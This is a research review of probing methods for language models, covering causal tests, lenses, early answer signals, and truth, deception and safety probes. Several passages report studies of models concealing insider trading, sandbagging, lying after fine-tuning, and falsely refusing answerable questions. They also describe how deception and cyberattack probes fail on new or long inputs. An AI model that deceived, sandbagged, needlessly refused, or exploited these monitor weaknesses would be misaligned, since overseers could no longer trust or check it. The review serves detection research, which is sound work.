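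The 100 principal directions with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe accounted for 35 percent of its total squared weight. Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on these directions alone and found no combination that affected the output. This rules out the possibility that the directions were effective only in combination.

Testing on held-out prompts would have revealed the overfitting. When the researchers fitted the probes to 80 percent of the prompts, the unpenalized probe's loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's losses were 0.27 and 0.28. Least squares can fit about half the variance of even a random target with 4,096 units and 8,000 examples.

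In a toy transformer with four layers of 64 units, the same problem did not show up on held-out data. The network predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the probes estimated the probability of each state given the sequence so far. The unpenalized probe had a held-out loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe. But steering along the unpenalized probe's directions had almost no effect on the output, with an intervention loss of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for both the ridge probe and DAS.

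One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 91.5 percent of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. This direction adds almost nothing to the probe's predictions, so testing on held-out data did not reveal the large weight. This is an extreme case, because a variance that small may be little more than rounding error.

Emneby and colleagues studied only one full-size language model. Their theory covers regression on numerical targets, while most probes are logistic. The theory explains why an unpenalized probe is likely to go wrong but doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find what the network uses. Even the best directions gave only partial control over the predicted decade. The researchers also chose the penalty using the same intervention loss they report, which slightly favors the ridge probe, although they compared only about a dozen penalties.

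They advise choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. As the penalty increases, the variance along the probe's direction keeps rising, but the intervention loss falls and then rises again, so choosing the penalty that gives the largest variance would make it too strong. The best ridge probe for birth years gave little weight to the direction of greatest variance, along which activations varied about 6,700 times as much as along the probe's own direction.

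### Which features carry a truth probe's effect?

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the features closest to it may not be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines this for the truth direction whose removal changed many of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers. The language model had to call statements true or false under instructions to answer deceptively.

The researchers ranked their sparse autoencoder's features in two ways. The first used |w·d_i|, which measures how closely feature i's direction d_i lines up with the probe's direction w. The second used the gradient of the model's answer, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False".

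The two rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Two random rankings would share about 0.02 and 2.4, so the overlap was far above chance but still only 11 to 14 percent. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features and measured the effects on the model's answers and on the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
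|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers. The researchers also used the probe to find the most effective set, by multiplying each feature's alignment by its activation and looking for a small set that reproduced the probe's score. A feature can align closely with the probe but contribute little because it is rarely active. Multiplying a weight by the standard deviation, as in the ridge example, corrects for much the same problem.

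In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so removing these features made the model answer "False" more often without making it more honest.

The truth direction came from a method with no penalty to choose. The researchers left a logistic regression probe out of the main analysis because its top features depended on the penalty. Its training accuracy was at least 98 percent at every penalty strength they tried, but the number of top 30 features it shared with the unpenalized version fell from about 23 at C = 1 to 18 at C = 0.1 and only 4 at C = 0.01. Two probes can therefore have nearly equal accuracy while relying on different features. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and the rankings could agree more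 closely elsewhere.

### Reading and steering favor different directions

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction to steer a model, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations to change what the model writes. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of class means. For a fair comparison, they scaled each edit so that all directions had the same effect on predictions for unrelated text.

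The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for steering toward true answers, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two did 27 to 56 percent better. When the probing and steering texts matched, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

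Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly a model's output responds to a small step along a direction. In four language models, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Across 50 concepts, the output was 26 percent more sensitive to steps along the difference between class means than to steps along a linear probe's direction.

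They then restricted the probes to the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, but steering scores rose by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model. The ordinary probes had evidently put weight on directions that improved their predictions slightly but barely affected the output.

No fixed direction is likely to work equally well in every context. Shafran and Geva also calculated the direction that would most promote a concept in each context. In another context, that direction was at most 40 percent as well aligned with the concept as that context's own best direction, and less than 10 percent as well aligned in early layers. In some contexts, adding a concept's direction made the model less likely to express the concept.

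### What weights can be used for

We can use a probe's weights as they are to score new examples and to calculate exactly how an edit will change the probe's score. The weights can also help us choose which units or features to test by intervention. For that, it makes sense to multiply each weight by how much its unit or feature varies, and to check whether the same ones rank highest with other regularization penalties and random seeds.

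The pattern or the difference of class means better shows where a property appears in a layer. If the goal is to change the network's output, researchers can choose the penalty by the effect of interventions on one set of examples and test it on another, comparing the results with those from random directions and the difference of class means.

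## Can a probe show when a network settles on its answer?

To find out when a network settles on an answer, we need a probe that predicts the answer the network will give, whether or not it is correct. We can tell such a probe apart from one that predicts the correct label only by testing it on inputs the network gets wrong.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied 102 multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-8B got wrong. Their probe, trained on the model's own answers, predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time.

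Even if a probe predicts the network's answer perfectly from a hidden layer, this shows only that the answer has become easy to read at that layer. To learn whether the remaining computation still affects the answer, researchers have to change that computation or cut it short.

### The logit lens

In a transformer, researchers can read a prediction from the residual stream at a middle layer without training a probe. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies these final steps to h_l, the residual stream at an earlier layer l:

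LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) · W_U

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In effect, the lens assumes that the remaining blocks add nothing.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trace the logit lens to a 2020 post by a writer called nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. The predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final one from layer to layer. The logit lens works badly on several later models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next word.

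The lens also systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model does. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large amount of text and compared the result with the average of the model's own predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

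One cause is that later blocks can shift the scores by a fixed amount. In a simplified network without normalization, the scores for "cat" and "dog" might be the values of two units, with the later blocks always adding 2 to the "dog" unit. If the units are at 1 and 0 in a middle layer, the logit lens predicts "cat", although the network is certain to answer "dog". Another cause is that layers can represent the same information along different directions, while W_U fits only the last layer's directions.

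### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both by fitting an affine map (a matrix A_l and a constant b_l) to each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l·h_l + b_l)

In the example, it would learn to add 2 to the "dog" unit. Training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the lens's prediction q_l to the model's final prediction p:

KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ p(v)·log(p(v) / q_l(v)), summed over all tokens v

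The loss is zero if the lens and the model give the same probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.28 bits. The loss does not use the correct next token, so the lens cannot lower it by learning facts that the model would get wrong.

A lens trained this way could still rely on early signs of the answer that the later blocks ignore. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removing them from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

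The lens can be used to measure prediction depth, the number of layers after which a model's top guess stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia 12B had learned each example. The model tended to settle in later layers on examples that it took longer to learn, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. The choice of lens can reverse the correlation. On a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

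### Right at an early layer, wrong at the end

An early exit is a classifier on a hidden layer that lets a network stop there and answer, which saves computation on easy inputs. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six early exits to trained image classifiers, at points between about 15 and 90 percent of the total computation. Each exit had a pooling step and one linear layer, and the rest of the network stayed frozen, so the exits were in effect linear probes for the correct label.

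The table shows their results for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. Both right-hand columns are percentages of all test pictures.

| Share of computation done | First correct answer here | Of these, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 15 | 4 |
| 45% | 14 | 3 |
| 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 4 | – |
| Never correct | 25 | – |

The network was right on 59 percent of the pictures, but for 75 percent of the pictures at least one of the seven classifiers was right. Kaya and colleagues call this 16-point gap the destructive effect of "overthinking". The gap was 13 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on CIFAR-10, and in some networks it accounted for up to half of all errors.

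These figures probably overstate how often a network loses an answer it had. Seven guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer. Two classifiers that are each 59 percent accurate and make independent errors would give at least one right answer 83 percent of the time. The early answers also come from classifiers that were trained on the correct labels and that the network never used. On the affected pictures, these classifiers gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. When VGG-16 stopped at the first sufficiently confident classifier, its accuracy rose from 58.6 to at most 60.4 percent, which recovers about 2 of the 16 points.

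The case is clearer in a version of VGG-16 with a backdoor, which Kaya and colleagues also studied. The backdoor made the network answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in a corner of the picture. On pictures with the square, the fourth early classifier was still right 87 percent of the time, the fifth 76 percent, the sixth 38 percent and the network's final answer 12 percent. Letting the network exit early raised its accuracy on these pictures to 84 percent.

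Language models show something similar when a prompt contains examples with wrong labels. Halawi and colleagues found in 2023 that such examples often affect predictions from earlier layers less than the final prediction. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test using the tuned lens on three models for which the logit lens did not work. On a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The final answers are wrong when judged by the correct labels, but the later layers may just be following the examples in the prompt.

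### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can ask at which token the answer becomes readable, as well as at which layer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that the layer depends on whether the model has already written its reasoning. When a model answered directly, a probe could read the answer only from the middle layers on, and best near the output, but after a model had written its reasoning, a probe could read the answer at every layer.

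In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed the last token before the reasoning begins, using the difference of class means to predict which of two answers the model would give. The table shows the probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance) for two of the paper's four tasks, and how many points of accuracy each model gained by writing out its reasoning.

| Model | Anachronisms: AUROC | Anachronisms: gain | Logic: AUROC | Logic: gain |
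|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 4.1 | 0.688 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.878 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | −10.4 | 0.707 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.0 | 0.690 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 11.8 | 0.778 | 10.2 |

The anachronism scores are too high for a probe that detects only the correct label. Gemma 2 2B answered 77 percent of these questions correctly, so such a probe would predict the model's own answers with an AUROC of about 0.8.

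Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer is harder to predict on tasks where reasoning helps more. This holds across tasks, but not across models on the logic task. There, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were the easiest to predict, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict.

Decisions to act can be readable early too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function. Before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both test collections. Their scores dipped soon after the reasoning began and were nearly perfect by its end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

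Such a decision can sometimes be predicted from the prompt alone. In one of the two collections, a prompt may list no tools, so it is obvious that the model won't call one. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a probe on the activations with a classifier that saw only the text, for a model that decides whether to intervene. Before any reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664 and the text classifier had 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. When the same model had to answer without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same place in the prompt as the first measurement, far above the text classifier's 0.621. So this model seems to decide while it writes its reasoning, or immediately if it has to answer without any.

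How early a probe can predict the answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step of their written reasoning, it compared a probe's prediction with that of a separate language model, which read the text so far and indicated whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU, where many questions mostly require recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the other model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved at similar rates.

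These probes used attention pooling over all the tokens so far. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance on the same models, even on questions where the pooled probes did well. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is still undecided.

### The answer or just the next word?

A model's reasoning often names several candidate answers, and the activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. Han and colleagues tested whether answer probes detect only this information. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong one. A probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6 percent of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. The final answer became readable only just before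 the model wrote it in its conclusion. Probe accuracy rose from 18 percent sixteen tokens before that point to 86 percent one token before.

Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result on multiple-choice questions. The probe for the final answer scored 63 points above always guessing the most common letter, while the probe for the next option mentioned scored 23 points above it. The first probe could predict the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, and an attempt to separate the effects of these differences failed because some probes did not train properly. Anyone who reports an early answer signal should also train a probe for the next option the model will mention.

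### Predicting success

A probe can also predict whether a model will be right without predicting what it will answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for mathematics problems before the model wrote anything. The table shows the AUROC of their probes on GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings, where success means that the most common of five answers was correct. The word-based classifier used only which words the problem contained.

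| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe predicted success less accurately as the model reasoned longer, which makes sense if more of the outcome depends on what happens during the reasoning. The researchers suggest that at high effort the signal is still there in a nonlinear form, because the probe with a hidden layer did better than the linear one.

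The gap between 0.64 and 0.76 may be partly chance. Each score is an average over three collections, one of which has 30 test problems. At high effort the model solved 93.3 percent of these, so it failed on two. If a probe ranked one of those failures at the bottom instead of the top, the average would change by 0.17.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used these predictions to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it, and matched the best model's accuracy on one collection of problems at about 70 percent lower cost. But the predictions may reveal little about when an answer forms, because a model's activations can reflect that a problem is hard before the model has any answer to it. The same kind of probe predicted how difficult the problems were for students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than it predicted how often the model itself succeeded (0.40 to 0.64).

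### Does the early signal determine the answer?

The simplest test is to remove the model's reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half its answers on anachronisms, the task where probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly. The models could answer without their own reasoning, but their answers were not fully settled, because other reasoning could still change them.

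Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, which means that much of the later reasoning wasn't needed to answer these questions. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes related work by Scalena and colleagues, who found a sharp "commitment boundary" in reasoning, after which more steps don't affect the answer.

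Cutting the text short doesn't show whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, so Cox and colleagues added that direction to the activations to push the model toward the other answer. This changed more answers than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to the probe's. In one case, the model defended its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. However, the researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the words of the answer rather than on an earlier decision. In a model trained specifically to reason, neither kind of push changed many answers.

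Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls in the same way. Their strongest steering reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the test collection and the direction of the change. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When one model was asked to play a song but had only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't, but under steering it set the volume to 100.

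Steering reversed 26 to 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, and 18 to 29 percent when it answered directly. We wouldn't expect this difference if the reasoning only justified a decision that was already fixed. But the steering also acted while the model wrote, so longer reasoning gave it more tokens to influence.

Some signals that a probe can read affect the text a model writes but not its final answer. In the puzzles with several candidates, Han and colleagues copied the activations from just before the model named one candidate to just before it named another. The model then named the copied candidate 70 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the activations came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent with no edit. The test was exploratory, and the change in which candidate the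 model named is unsurprising, since activations just before a word must help produce it.

Other signals predict the outcome but give no control over it. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to combine numbers into a target by trial and error, backing up when it reached a dead end. Early in the search, linear probes already predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Steering along the probes' directions in all 22 attention heads (the separate units of the attention modules) corrected 3 of 256 answers and spoiled 7. Steering along the difference of class means corrected at most 5 and spoiled 4. Even vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent improvement. A direction can reflect how well a search is going without containing the next step, and in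 that case strengthening it wouldn't help the model find the solution.

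## Do probes keep working on new kinds of input?

Probes often fail on new kinds of input, even if they did well on held-out data. Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a feature that correlates with the label in one set also correlates with it in the other. A probe can learn to detect that feature instead of the property itself. To find out which one it has learned, researchers have to test it on out-of-distribution data where the feature no longer correlates with the label.

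### A probe for what sounds familiar

Suppose we train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The true ones also sound more familiar, because people often mention a city together with its country. Say the layer has two units, one for truth and one for familiarity. The truth unit is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The familiarity unit is 2 if the city and country often occur together and −2 if they don't. If we train the probe on these two statements by taking the difference of class means, it gets a weight of 1 on the truth unit and 4 on the familiarity unit.

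| Statement | Truth unit | Familiarity unit | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −0.5 | −2 | −8.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in France | −0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0.5 | −2 | −7.5 | 0.5 |

The first probe classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. When the negated statements are added to the training data, the familiarity unit has the same mean activation for both classes, so the probe's weight on that unit falls to zero.

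The conditions for this mistake exist in real language models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the truth of statements with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to their text. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. It was negative because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

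### Truth probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's hidden layers to recognize true statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark recount.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. Some of Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest this. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y", so a probe for one form would label true statements of the other as false, and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were aligned. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities also changed across layers, from opposite in early layers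 to roughly at right angles and finally aligned.

Later researchers therefore trained truth probes on plain and negated statements together, but other features still correlated with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three language models answer yes-or-no questions, both as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. The table gives the AUROC of four earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

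| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Only the wrong answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
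| New: statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first test, a probe can succeed just by distinguishing the assistant's prompt from the character's, so the second test puts both answers after the same prompt. In the third, the model has to answer a question like "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but only the wrong answer, "[11]", uses them. The right answer is written "(13)". The first probe in the table ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 90 percent of the time, so it had evidently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions more than whether it was true.

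The new probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because its training data included true answers that disobey an instruction. Its score on the second test is better evidence, because none of these characters appeared in its training data. But removing known correlates may leave others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

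### Proficiency probes that did not transfer

Correlates can also come from the way researchers assemble a dataset. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the recorded levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes large errors more heavily.

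On held-out essays from the same collections, the average kappa was 0.587. When the researchers left one collection out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379, just 0.043 above a baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words. Nonlinear probes and larger models did not prevent the drop.

A probe could do well on familiar collections by recognizing which one an essay came from, because the collections differ in level. Only two of the 806 Italian essays were above level B1 (lower intermediate), while only one of 488 essays in an English collection was below it. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the collections used different rating methods. The simple baseline lost about 0.11, and the probes lost nearly twice that.

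### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect an intention to deceive. They gave the model each factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens, so that a fragment like "The blue whale is the" could still be completed truthfully or falsely. They trained a logistic regression to classify which instruction the model had received.

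They tested the probe on very different behavior: concealing insider trading, deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and playing characters who have a reason to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the original detection rate as at least 96 percent, at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of honest answers.

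Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by the average score of its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-playing data from 96 to 73.2 percent.

The same recipe did much worse on other datasets. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets. On one, where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. They also cite earlier work in which such probes flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

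Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe could therefore separate deceptive from honest answers in nearly every dataset, but the original recipe often found a different direction. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the choice of facts. Using one pair of instructions chosen on validation data raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice was based on the test scores.

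Probes can also fail on lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, for example to assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. It also did no better than chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so the failure in this case seems to come from the kind of lie and not just the fine-tuning.

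### Good ranking, no detections

A detector with a high AUROC may still catch nothing. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar probe on hazardous questions that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes falsely claims it can't answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions. A high AUROC means only that lies usually score higher than honest answers to the same kind of question, and both can still score below a threshold set on other text.

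The wording of the replies could also explain most of the probe's ranking. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags denials has an AUROC of 0.916. Among lies and honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe's AUROC was 0.779, and 97.5 percent of random directions scored below 0.733.

### Restricting what a probe can read

If a probe relies on directions that are useful only in its training data, leaving them out might help it work on new kinds of input. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing data from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They searched the top 100 principal components of the training activations for a small set that transferred well.

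With the full activations, the probe's AUROC was 0.706 for reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. Keeping only about 15 components, chosen using labeled examples from the new data, raised these to about 0.93 and 0.83. The probe's weights still came entirely from the role-playing data. This shows that a transferable probe exists, but someone who has labeled examples of the new kind could train a probe on them instead.

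Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose components without the new data. Choosing those with the most variance or the most weight in the original probe did not work on these two tests. They then had a language model describe each component from the examples with the highest and lowest values, and judge how likely the component was to generalize. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 for insider trading but only 0.662 for sandbagging. These results cover one model and one training set.

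Al Zami and colleagues used a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive and honest roles. On Llama, this direction averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, while probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. But on Qwen2.5 72B, the role-play direction did worse than the single-dataset probes (0.453 against 0.559). Training a probe on several datasets together may work about as well as the role-play direction. On Llama, excluding the hazardous questions, a probe trained this way scored 0.915 and the role-play direction scored 0.917.

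### Covering more kinds of examples

Whether a probe needs many kinds of training examples depends on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used language models to write training conversations for three probes on Gemma 3 27B. The last two columns of the table show how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation did on the other kinds.

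| What the probe detects | Kinds of conversation | Examples needed for half the possible gain | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot is at stake | 4 | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm someone | 4 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 6 | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When training and test examples were of the same kind, about 7 to 11 synthetic examples produced half the gain in all three cases. Instruction following needs more data because its kinds of examples have less in common. Examples of needless refusals, for instance, may teach a probe little about replies that contradict a document the user supplied. Before collecting more data, a researcher can train on one kind and test on the others to see whether more variety is likely to help.

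### Probes in Google's Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google DeepMind uses in its public Gemini models. Such probes are cheap to run because they use activations the model already computes to answer the user. Checking every prompt with a second language model could double the cost, while the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as that check.

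The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users can also submit whole collections of computer code. Many probes failed on these long prompts. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention pooling | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
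| Same training, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention pooling in windows of 10 tokens, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention pooling, long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes a short request. If the request's 500 tokens score 4 and the other 899,500 score −1, the average is −0.997, compared with −1 without the request. Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this, but a long prompt is more likely to contain harmless tokens that score high. If one in 100,000 does, we would expect nine in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Averaging over a window of ten tokens reduces both problems, because a single odd token has less influence and the rest of the prompt can't dilute the request.

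Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe could be trained on short prompts alone. It isn't purely linear, because a small neural network processes each token's activations before pooling.

When attacks developed over several turns of conversation, the linear probe missed 63 percent of them and the windowed probe still missed 26 percent, even though the training data included such conversations. The researchers conclude that probes need both better pooling and varied training data. They also sent the least certain cases, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though the margins of error were wide.

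### Detection without evidence of use

A detector only has to sort its inputs correctly. The Gemini probe would be just as useful if Gemini didn't use the direction the probe measures, as long as that direction still correlated with cyberattack requests. Cooney and colleagues make the same point about lie detectors. A lie detector that responds to misbehavior in general could still help auditors find models with harmful goals. But it couldn't support a confident claim about what a model believes, and they think no current method can.

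We learn more about what a probe has found when it transfers well. A truth probe that works on both plain and negated statements can't be relying on familiarity alone, because familiarity would give the wrong answer on one of the two sets. Testing on pictures in another style, as Kutluozen and colleagues did, can rule out features specific to one style. Each new test rules out a correlate only if the correlate and the property no longer go together in the new inputs.

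Transfer still doesn't show that the network uses the property. In the example with two units, the probe trained on all four statements would work equally well if every later layer ignored the truth unit. Interventions, such as the ablations that changed some of a model's true-or-false answers, can test whether the network uses the property. Marks and Tegmark made language models treat false statements as true and vice versa by editing their activations. Edits along the difference of class means changed the output more than edits along other probes' directions, although the directions transferred about equally well.

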